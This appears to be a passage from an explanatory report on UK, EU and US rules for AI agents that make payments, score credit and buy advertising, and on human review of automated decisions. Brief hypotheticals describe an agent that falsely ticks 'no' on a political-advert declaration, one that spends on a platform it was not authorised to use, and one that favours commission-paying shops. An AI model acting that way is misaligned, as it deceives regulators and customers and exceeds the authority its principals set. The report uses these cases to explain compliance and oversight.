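A shopper's signature does not prove that the shopper read the text before signing, or that a cartridge the agent buys fits the shopper's printer. Limits on amounts and dates are easy to check, but a condition such as "good value" depends on the agent's judgement.

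The signatures also don't change the law on authentication. The shopper may well have used two factors on 1 October, a phone and a fingerprint, but there was no specific amount or payee to link them to. The intent mandate could plausibly count as consent to a series of payments if the bank agreed to accept it in that form, which banks could do by contract today. But banks can't waive dynamic linking by contract, so a payment made in the shopper's absence still needs an exception or a change in the rules.

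Visa and Mastercard focus more on identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has an agent sign its messages to a shop's website, so the shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them a token to use in place of the card number. The network can restrict the token, or cancel it without replacing the shopper's card. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which links the consumer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in one signed record.

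American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by errors by AI agents registered with the company. This is closer to what a shopper wants, because it pays out when the record shows that something went wrong. But the promise is a commercial term that American Express can narrow or withdraw, and it doesn't cover people who use an unregistered agent or a different card.

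Mills also worries that these schemes don't work together. One group of standards comes from commerce and payments and another from companies' internal identity systems, and each group includes incompatible versions. A shopper who cancels an agent's permission on one platform may leave it active on another. Each scheme's own rules would also decide who bears a loss.

Incompatibility need not limit the use of agents where one company controls most of the system. Mills reports that Alipay, the Chinese payment platform, handled 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February 2026.

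### The Mills Review

The FCA's review, published on 6 July 2026, describes five roles for a person who uses AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver is a human in the loop, and an observer is a human on the loop. Payment law currently accommodates the approver fairly well, but the ink buyer wants to be an observer.

Not many consumers want that yet. Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with UK bank accounts online for the review in April 2026:

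- 36% would use AI that assists them.
- 30% would use AI that acts with their permission.
- 20% would use AI that acts autonomously within goals they had set, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults.
- 24% said that nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

The 20% figure is better evidence of curiosity than of demand, because people were reacting to descriptions of products, and saying yes to a description is much easier than handing over a debit card. An online panel may also be more comfortable with technology than the public as a whole.

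In the survey, 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong. Yet only 40% correctly said they would have no formal route to redress after relying on a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. The rest either didn't know or thought protections existed.

Mills says consumers should be able to give an agent "bounded, revocable consent", and firms should be able to verify the agent's authority in real time without asking the customer to confirm every step. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, sums this up as bounded, revocable and verifiable authority. In the ink example, the £40 limit and the end date bound the authority. The shopper also needs a way to revoke it that takes effect everywhere at once, and Inkwell and the bank need to verify that the mandate is live before the payment goes through.

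Verification also requires the agent to have an identity. The UK has no legal definition of agent identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. A firm may be unable to tell an agent requesting a payment from an impersonator. Mills wants each agent to have its own ID, linked to the verified identity of the person behind it. The review cites Estonia, where 99% of citizens have a digital ID, as evidence that near-universal schemes are useful, but does not propose one for the UK.

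The fifth of the review's seven recommendations is that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. The framework would build on existing rules and set minimum conditions, including valid instructions, mandates with clear limits and a way to revoke them, and a link to an identity. Mills prefers to develop the standards through open finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, investments and other products, but admits that open finance may mature more slowly than AI spreads. That is a serious drawback for payments, which agents are already making. The review's other main option, a separate protocol for trusted agents, looks better suited to payments.

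The first recommendation is to review the regulatory perimeter. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* gives a timetable of three to six months, so the work should finish by about January 2027. The other recommendations are broader and include improving coordination across the financial system, monitoring the move to autonomous AI, expanding the FCA's AI Lab, using AI in supervision, and developing a free public service to help people manage money. All seven are proposals for the FCA's board to consider, and none permits an agent to make payments.

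### New UK payment rules

On 25 March 2026, before the review came out, the FCA said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) called this the regulator's most concrete policy commitment on the technology so far, because the FCA had previously preferred to apply existing rules. However, it does not commit the FCA to changing those rules. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* places the FCA's commitment within joint work with the Treasury to modernise payment law.

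The Treasury followed with its consultation on 14 July. It accepted that the 2017 regulations "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI" and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Responses were due by 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*.

The government had already decided to remove the requirements for strong customer authentication from the regulations and let the FCA write rules based on outcomes, which may be the most important change for agents. The Treasury argued that the current standards have reduced fraud but created too much friction for customers. Under the new rules, the FCA could, for example, accept a check on the day the shopper signs the mandate, as long as the bank can confirm that each later payment stays within it. Pinsent Masons suggest a similar arrangement,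 in which the user's approval creates a token with a limited life and scope that the agent presents each time it pays.

Such a rule would help the ink buyer, but it would also let one approval cover many payments. A criminal who tricks someone into signing a bad mandate could get a payment every month instead of just one. The FCA would probably need to require low default limits, a notice after each payment and an easy way to cancel.

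In October the FCA said it planned a framework for agentic finance. The framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Banks want it soon, and Liang (2026), in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*, reports that their trade association has asked for clearer rules on digital verification. For now, Albu reports, the FCA has told firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. In its latest examples of good and poor practice, the FCA emphasises that agents need clear limits, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

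### Consumer law and the purchase itself

A payment can be properly authorised even if the seller misdescribed what it was selling. Such misdescriptions fall under UK consumer law, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. On 9 March 2026, the CMA published a research paper on AI agents and consumers, along with guidance for businesses.

According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the paper warns that people may delegate purchases in ways they can no longer easily check. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and didn't notice, which suggests the worry is justified. The paper also warns of collusion between businesses' agents.

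According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), consumer law applies to what an agent does just as it applies to what a person does, and businesses are responsible if their agent does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) adds that this holds even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of global annual turnover without going to court. It also advises businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, particularly if that might surprise them.

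The guidance is mainly about agents that work for businesses, such as those that handle refunds or recommend products. But a company that offers consumers a shopping agent is a business too. If it advertises an agent that finds the cheapest ink, but the agent favours shops that pay the company a commission, the company is probably misleading its customers, even if every payment was under £40.

Sellers may be harder to deal with. Suppose Inkwell falsely tells the agent that only two cartridges are left, and the agent buys both. The test in UK law is generally whether a misleading claim would lead the average consumer to make a different decision. Here no consumer saw the claim, and an agent may react to it quite differently from a person.

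## When can a person insist on a human credit decision?

When a machine refuses a loan application in the EU or the UK, the applicant can usually insist that a human review the refusal, but can rarely insist that a human make the original decision. US federal law gives no right to a human review but requires the lender to explain the refusal. Credit applicants can enforce their own rights against the lender. In trading, by contrast, price collars and kill switches protect the market and the firm, and no member of the public can demand that a person look at a particular order.

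### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are banned in principle, and the applicant doesn't have to object first. There are three exceptions:

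- Contract: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
- Law: EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- Consent: the person has explicitly agreed.

Suppose a nurse applies for an €8,000 car loan and a model refuses it within seconds. The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but whether automating the decision was "necessary" is open to argument. A bank with 50,000 applications a week could plausibly argue that it can't offer instant loans any other way. A lender whose staff decided every application until last year would find that harder to argue.

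If a lender relies on consent to automate its credit decisions, an applicant can refuse, and the lender must then decide another way, presumably with a human. This is the applicant's best chance of getting a human decision from the start. If the lender turns away everyone who refuses, the consent it gets from other applicants may not be valid, because consent has to be freely given.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The human reviewer can still refuse the loan.

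The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership. A traditional scorecard with ten fields can easily avoid such data, but an AI agent that reads six months of bank statements may well find payments to a clinic or a union subscription. The contract exception alone would not let the lender base an automated decision on those payments.

Article 22 is unchanged for now, but its contract exception may become easier to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the exception even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the first compromise text from the Council, which represents member states, dropped the change.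 White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its position in October 2026 and now has to negotiate with the Parliament.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for ordinary consumer loans. It lets a consumer ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The assessment need not be solely automated, so a lender can't avoid this duty by having an employee sign off. Because this is a directive, a consumer's rights depend on whether their country has passed the necessary law.

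### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency. SCHUFA, a German agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

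That defence failed in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. The Court went through the conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. It must be based solely on automated processing, which SCHUFA's calculation was.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

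A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would have no way to get the score explained. The agency wouldn't have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

Under the ruling, agencies need their own exception. An agency usually has no contract with the applicant and may not have explicit consent, so it may have to rely on national law. The German court had serious doubts about Germany's provision, which regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

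Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. If a bank often lends to people with low scores because it also looks closely at their income and savings, the agency might fall outside Article 22. The Court gave no percentage at which a score becomes decisive.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the lender must explain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This explanation didn't seem to match the real assessment, because it suggested that her credit was good.

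In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The Court's approach differed from that of an expert appointed by the Austrian court, who thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers.

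For the nurse, a wholly automated lender would have to explain roughly the following:

- which personal data the model used, such as monthly income, existing debts and three missed payments
- how the model used that data to reach this particular result
- what the result means for the application.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender might write that the model would have approved the loan if the nurse had missed one payment instead of three. This is more useful than a formula because the nurse may know that two of the missed payments belong to someone else.

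But a model with 300 inputs allows many such comparisons, and the lender chooses which to disclose. Perhaps the nurse would have got the loan if they were ten years older, but knowing this gives them nothing to correct. If a language model made the decision, the lender would also have to run the application again to check that the comparison holds. As with trades, the lender can't rely on the model's own explanation.

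A lender can't refuse to explain a credit decision simply because its model is a trade secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, says the company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use the scoring system. Its Annex III classifies AI as high-risk when it evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except when used to detect financial fraud. This category does not cover loans to companies.

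AI agents that trade, make payments or buy advertising are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but a particular task can still make an agent high-risk. The list includes targeting job adverts and assessing creditworthiness, and a payment agent is probably doing the latter if it decides whether a customer may borrow to pay for a purchase. Reed Smith reports that the Commission's AI Act help desk classifies agents by risk in broadly the same way as other AI systems.

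The main duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | People can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure |
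| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority; monitor the system and keep its logs; suspend it if it may present a serious enough risk; tell applicants about its use |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a harmful decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person affected |

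Article 14 requires that someone be able to step in, not that a person approve each loan. For credit, this also means having a plan for the applications that arrive afterwards. Suppose a lender stops a model that handles 2,000 applications a day. Four employees who need ten minutes for each application can decide fewer than 200 in an eight-hour day. Managers who know this may hesitate to stop a faulty model, so the lender should decide in advance whether to hire temporary staff, use an older model or stop accepting applications.

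Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give a right to an explanation.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *The EU AI Act* (2026), from the law firm blog Data Protection Report, confirms that the package moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of the high-risk duties, but it depends on the same classification, so in practice it probably starts on the same date.

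Systems already on the market by then also have a grace period, whose scope the Omnibus clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They generally have to comply only after a significant change to their design. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so much will depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

### The UK's right of challenge

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, took full effect on 5 February 2026. A lender can now generally make a wholly automated credit decision without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, and the main remaining restriction is on sensitive data. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK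 ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

A UK lender must tell applicants about an automated credit decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Applicants can't stop the model from making the decision, but they can insist that a person review a refusal.

The ICO published draft guidance on safeguards for automated decisions on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a general privacy notice is not enough, and a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. The ICO also wants an audit trail of the key points in the decision. The person who reviews a refusal needs the authority to change it, suitable training and access to all the relevant data, including any new evidence from the applicant. If reviewers often reverse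 refusals, the lender should find out whether the model is the cause.

The lender has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. An applicant who needs a car within days will probably have borrowed elsewhere by then, at a higher rate.

The rules extend beyond new loans. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) includes examples of a bank automatically deciding whether to offer a higher credit limit and of one freezing an account because of suspected fraud. But a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a decision of its own. The same is presumably true of a system that applies a rule rejecting every loan applicant under 18.

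This guidance is still a draft. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The statutory duties apply regardless, and the final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied it, disclose any score it used and explain how to dispute errors.

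The nurse might receive a letter with two reasons, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "delinquent credit obligations". This is less informative than a good European explanation, which might say how many missed payments affected the decision. But the right to reasons applies whether or not an employee was involved. Neither federal law lets the applicant demand that a person reconsider the decision.

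The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in 2022 and 2023 circulars that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB has since retreated from guidance in general and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender shouldn't treat the circulars as settled authority. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies regardless of the circulars.

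California and Colorado have gone further, but their main duties do not apply until 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have an extra year to comply. They will then have to give notice before using it and explain its use on request. They will also have to let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The regulations cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts personal data subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes much of the data banks collect from borrowers.

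Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. RMAI's *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law*, an alert from a debt industry association, confirms that these include lending decisions. Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*, a news summary, lists notice, individual explanations, a right to correct data and meaningful human review among the law's requirements. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

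### Does confirming a score count as human involvement?

Article 22 and its UK replacement cover only solely automated decisions, but a lender almost certainly can't avoid them by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. By 2019, the ICO and the EU's data protection authorities had advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not routinely apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

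The ICO's new draft is stricter. The reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the power to change the outcome. This review must happen for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count because they miss some applicants, and designing the model doesn't count either.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads SCHUFA as settling the point for the EU, because the banks followed the scores in almost all cases even if humans were involved. This slightly overstates the ruling, since the Court treated SCHUFA's score as the automated decision and didn't rule on how much work a bank employee must do. But under the Court's reasoning, having an employee simply approve the score does little to avoid Article 22, because the score itself can fall under it.

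The rate at which reviewers disagree with the model can also mislead, because it can suggest independent judgement even when reviewers almost never overturn the model's refusals. Suppose a lender's model scores 1,000 applicants and recommends refusing 200 of them. A reviewer refuses 197 of those, and also refuses 150 of the 800 that the model would accept. The reviewer disagrees with the model in 153 cases, or about 15%, but the score almost entirely decides the outcome for applicants with low scores, who have only a 1.5% chance of getting the loan.

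Even a figure like 98.5% doesn't prove rubber-stamping on its own, so the lender also needs evidence of what the reviewer did, such as which documents they opened, how long they took and what reasons they gave. Good intentions are weak evidence because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion. The ICO's impact assessment for its draft, ICO (2026), found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

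The table shows how much difference the reviewer makes under each law.

| Law | Reviewer merely confirms the score | Reviewer genuinely decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably applies | Does not apply to the lender's decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review on request | The same, if the assessment involved automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86, probably from December 2027 | Explanation due unless other EU law provides one | The same, if the decision relied on the system's output |
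| UK rules | Apply | Do not apply |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Reasons due | Reasons due |
| California, from January 2027 | Applies, unless the data is exempt | Does not apply |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Applies | Applies if the system still materially influences the decision |

Genuine human involvement in every case takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, 2,000 applications a day would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. If the model refuses 600 of those applicants and 5% of them ask for a review, reviewing their cases would take five hours at the same pace. A UK lender would therefore often do better to admit that its decisions are automated and have staff review the refusals that people challenge. An EU lender could do the same if it can show that one of the three exceptions applies.

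## What do regulators require when AI buys advertising?

Advertisers must follow the same rules on truthfulness, targeting and disclosure whether a person or an AI agent buys the advert. Regulators rarely limit how much an advertiser spends, how fast it spends or who approves the spending. Those limits come mainly from contracts, company law and voluntary industry standards, with partial exceptions for political and government advertising. Someone who sees an advert usually can't insist that a person review the decision to show it to them, although a borrower who is refused a loan often can insist on such a review.

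### Adverts that nobody wrote or chose

The ASA, the UK advertising industry's self-regulator, applies the CAP Code, which has no rules specific to AI. According to the ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, those rules apply however an advertiser generates, edits or targets its content, and UK law has no blanket duty to disclose the use of AI.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) holds advertisers responsible for headlines that automated tools write for them. In its ruling *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, an online clinic had used a Google tool that writes headlines to match what people search for, and the tool produced "Weight loss Injections". All injectable weight-loss drugs are prescription-only in the UK, and companies may not advertise prescription-only drugs to the public. The ASA ruled against the clinic, even though the clinic hadn't written the headline and had withdrawn the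 adverts before the investigation began.

The ASA holds advertisers primarily responsible for their adverts even when Google's tools produce them. Its *AI and Deepfakes* cites *Stripe & Stare Ltd*, a ruling on a pyjama company whose agency ran a campaign through Performance Max, Google's automated advertising system. Lewis Silkin explain that the system picked a photograph of a model in an unbuttoned top from the inner pages of the company's website. The advert appeared on a gaming site, and the ASA found it irresponsible.

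An advertiser can also breach the Code with an advert it has never seen. In the ASA's *Golden Vape UK Ltd* ruling, the seller had listed vapes on eBay, whose terms let other companies advertise sellers' listings. One of those companies placed an unlawful vape advert on Google. Golden Vape didn't know about the advert and could not opt out, but the ASA still held it responsible. In *Glamour Shots*, an eBay marketing partner said it chose adverts automatically, without manual review, because the catalogue was so large. The ASA again held the seller responsible.

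This is harsh on small sellers, and Golden Vape seems particularly unlucky. But if the ASA excused adverts that nobody had approved, advertisers would have a good reason to stop approving them.

The Code also covers prices that a machine selects. Gordons' *ASA Upholds Complaint Against Hotel Booking Site* describes an advert that offered a Sheffield hotel "From £28". Booking.com said that Google had chosen the dates and the price, and showed that seven customers had paid that price. The ASA wanted evidence that a large proportion of the rooms cost £28, and ruled the claim misleading.

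A shoe retailer whose agent writes thousands of adverts a month may find it impractical to approve every one. It can control what goes into them by denying the agent access to unsuitable photographs, checking the price feed and using software to block certain words. It should also check a sample of the finished adverts. The ASA also monitors adverts, and its own AI system found both the Phlo and the Booking.com adverts.

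In the US, the FTC polices adverts under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so an advertiser gains little by arguing that its AI agent didn't intend to deceive.

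The advertiser also needs evidence before it makes a claim. If the retailer's agent finds that "lasts 1,000 miles" sells more shoes than "hard-wearing", the retailer needs a test that supports the 1,000 miles before the advert runs. An agent that tries hundreds of phrases and keeps the ones that sell is quite likely to choose an attractive but untrue claim.

The same standard applies to claims about the agent. Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026) describes how the FTC has applied it in a series of settlements over deceptive claims about AI, the latest in March 2026. An advertising agency that promises clients a 30% saving from its buying agent needs reliable evidence for that figure.

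The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks an FTC order or certain FTC rules, such as its 2024 ban on fake reviews. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. It is unclear how a court would count the violations if an agent wrote 400 versions of one fake review.

### Targeting and public archives in the EU

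The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its advertising duties on online platforms, not on the advertisers that use them. Under Article 26, a platform must label each advert, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. The platform may not target adverts by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or religion. Article 28 bans adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Osborne Clarke (2025) say that the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors are not binding but will serve as a benchmark.

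An agent that buys through a platform can use only the targeting options the platform offers. This limit is useful, but an agent might get around it without anyone intending it to. For example, if a retailer uploads a customer list that includes orders for orthopaedic shoes, the agent could build an audience that is effectively a list of people with foot problems. The retailer would then be responsible for that audience under data protection law.

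Article 39 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep a public, searchable archive of adverts. Each entry must stay available while the advert runs and for one year afterwards. It shows the advert, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached, but not the price. A researcher could see that the retailer's agent aimed an advert at women under 30 in France and reached 80,000 people, but not how much it paid.

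A platform that breaches the DSA risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120m, partly for failings in its advertising archive.

### Political adverts and the sums paid

EU law requires records of spending on political adverts. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It covers advertising by or for political actors, and messages that are likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation.

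| Article | Main duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agencies, platforms and other providers record the sums they invoiced, whether the money was public or private and from inside or outside the EU, and who the sponsor was | Seven years |
| 12 | Publishers state the total sums in a notice available with the advert | Keep the notice for seven years |
| 13 | Publishers make online adverts and their notices available in a public EU repository | From publication on very large platforms, within 72 hours elsewhere; available until seven years after the advert last ran |
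| 16 | Providers answer requests from national authorities | Eight working days, or 48 hours in the last month before a vote; smaller firms get longer |
| 19 | Whoever controls the targeting data discloses whether AI targeted or delivered the advert, and how | Keep the targeting policy for seven years |

Under Article 25, the maximum fine for most breaches is 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on targeting, including the explicit consent requirement, and can impose fines of up to €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

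An ordinary company's agent could run political adverts by accident. Suppose a solar panel company gives an agent €50,000 to sell panels, and the agent runs more adverts urging people to support a subsidy bill because those get more clicks. These adverts would probably count as political, because someone could reasonably conclude that they are designed to influence legislation.

Article 7 requires the platform or agency to ask whether the advert is political. The sponsor must answer truthfully and is responsible for the answer. If the agent ticks "no" for a political advert to get the campaign running, the company has made a false declaration. With a turnover of €10m, it could be fined up to €600,000, 12 times the agent's budget. The declaration should therefore require human approval, whatever the advert costs.

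Regulation 2024/900 requires companies to record and publish the sums spent on political adverts but doesn't cap spending. It also restricts who can buy them. For example, a company ultimately controlled by a non-EU business can't sponsor adverts about a vote in the three months before it. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU in 2025 rather than comply, so there are now fewer places to buy them.

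National election law is a clearer case of regulation that limits spending. The UK, for instance, caps what parties and candidates may spend on their campaigns, and exceeding the cap can be an offence. A party that lets an AI agent buy adverts in the last week of a campaign needs a hard limit that counts everything else it has spent on the campaign.

The UK government also controls its own advertising spending. Departments need approval for spending covered by these controls, and Government Communications, which runs them, issues a code that must appear in all the campaign's briefs and paperwork. Departments then report performance every quarter and evaluate the campaign at the end of the year. A department's AI agent shouldn't be able to buy anything until it has the code. These rules are closer to internal spending controls than to regulation, and they don't apply to private advertisers.

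### What a budget of £100 a day means

Most advertisers set a budget on the platform where they buy, and on Google that budget is a daily average. According to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*, a campaign may spend up to twice its daily budget in one day, but over a month the advertiser won't pay more than 30.4 times that budget (30.4 is the average number of days in a month).

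With an average daily budget of £100, a campaign could work like this:

1. On a busy Monday the campaign spends £200. This is within the contract, because the daily limit is £200.
2. It does the same every day for 15 days, which comes to £3,000.
3. On the 16th it spends another £40 and reaches the monthly limit of £3,040.
4. The campaign then stops until the first of the next month.

If Google delivers more advertising than the limit allows, it credits the difference. Advertisers can check this by comparing the "served cost" with the "billed cost" in their reports. They can't opt out of the daily variation. According to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, the daily limit may not apply to some types of campaign.

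Since 1 June 2026, Google's system has tried to spend up to the full monthly limit even when an advertiser runs adverts on only some days. In *Your daily budget is… not really your daily budget?*, Rooijmans gives the example of a daily budget of $100 on 20 active days, which can cost $3,040 instead of $2,000. To stay within $2,000, the advertiser would have to set the daily budget at $65.79.

Changing the budget mid-month can also raise the total. Google states that spending after the change won't exceed the new daily budget multiplied by the remaining days, but the days before the change may already have cost double the old daily budget. The table applies these terms to a daily budget of £100 in a 30-day month.

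| Situation | What the advertiser might expect | Maximum under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| One day | £100 | £200 |
| Every day for a month | £3,000 | £3,040 |
| 20 scheduled days | £2,000 | £3,040 |
| Eight weekend days | £800 | £1,600 |
| Budget raised to £110 from day 16 | £3,150 | £4,650 |

The last row matters most for AI agents. A human marketer might change a budget once a month, but an agent that tries to improve results could change it every day. Each change starts a new calculation, so the monthly limit may give much less protection than it appears to.

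A company that wants to spend no more than £3,000 a month therefore needs its own hard limit, which pauses every campaign when the total gets close. A spending limit on the payment card is a useful backup, but it stops only the payment. The company would still owe Google for clicks it had already received.

### Disputes and refunds

In 2005 two advertisers sued Google in California, alleging that it had charged them more than the daily budgets they had set. Google's terms then allowed it to exceed the budget by 20% on a given day, compared with 100% now. Google settled in 2009 for $20m in cash and advertising credits.

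On 23 April 2023, a fault in Meta's advertising system used up many advertisers' daily budgets within hours, at prices well above normal. Meta acknowledged a technical problem and later refunded some advertisers, without a regulator ordering it to.

A daily budget is a poor defence against this kind of fault. If a retailer has a daily budget of £1,000 and the price of reaching a thousand people rises from £10 to £40, it reaches 25,000 people instead of 100,000 without exceeding its budget. A maximum price would work better, along with an alert when a campaign spends half its daily budget by early morning.

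### A standing budget in a US listed company

US listed companies have a legal duty that does concern how they authorise spending. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977 after a series of bribery scandals, applies to all their transactions, including advertising. It requires internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

- Transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation.
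- The company records transactions well enough to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets.
- Nobody gets access to assets without management's authorisation.
- The company compares its records with its actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

Because authorisation can be "general", management can let an agent place 10 million bids by approving a budget and the conditions for using it, rather than each bid. Suppose a listed shoe company authorises an agent to spend up to $3m in a quarter and no more than $50,000 a day, on five named platforms. If the agent spends $46,000 in one day on three of them, every bid follows the authorisation. If it opens an account with a sixth platform and spends $20,000 there, those purchases are unauthorised, even though total spending is well within the $3m budget.

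The agent might set average daily budgets that add up to exactly the $50,000 daily limit, and Google might spend $90,000 on the first day of a sale. Google's terms allow this even though it exceeds what management authorised. The company should either authorise spending by the month or have the agent set budgets that total half the daily limit.

A single overspend doesn't necessarily breach the statute, which requires a system that gives reasonable assurance. The Exchange Act defines this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. If the shoe company's software detects the $20,000 the next morning, blocks the sixth platform and alerts the finance team, the system has arguably worked.

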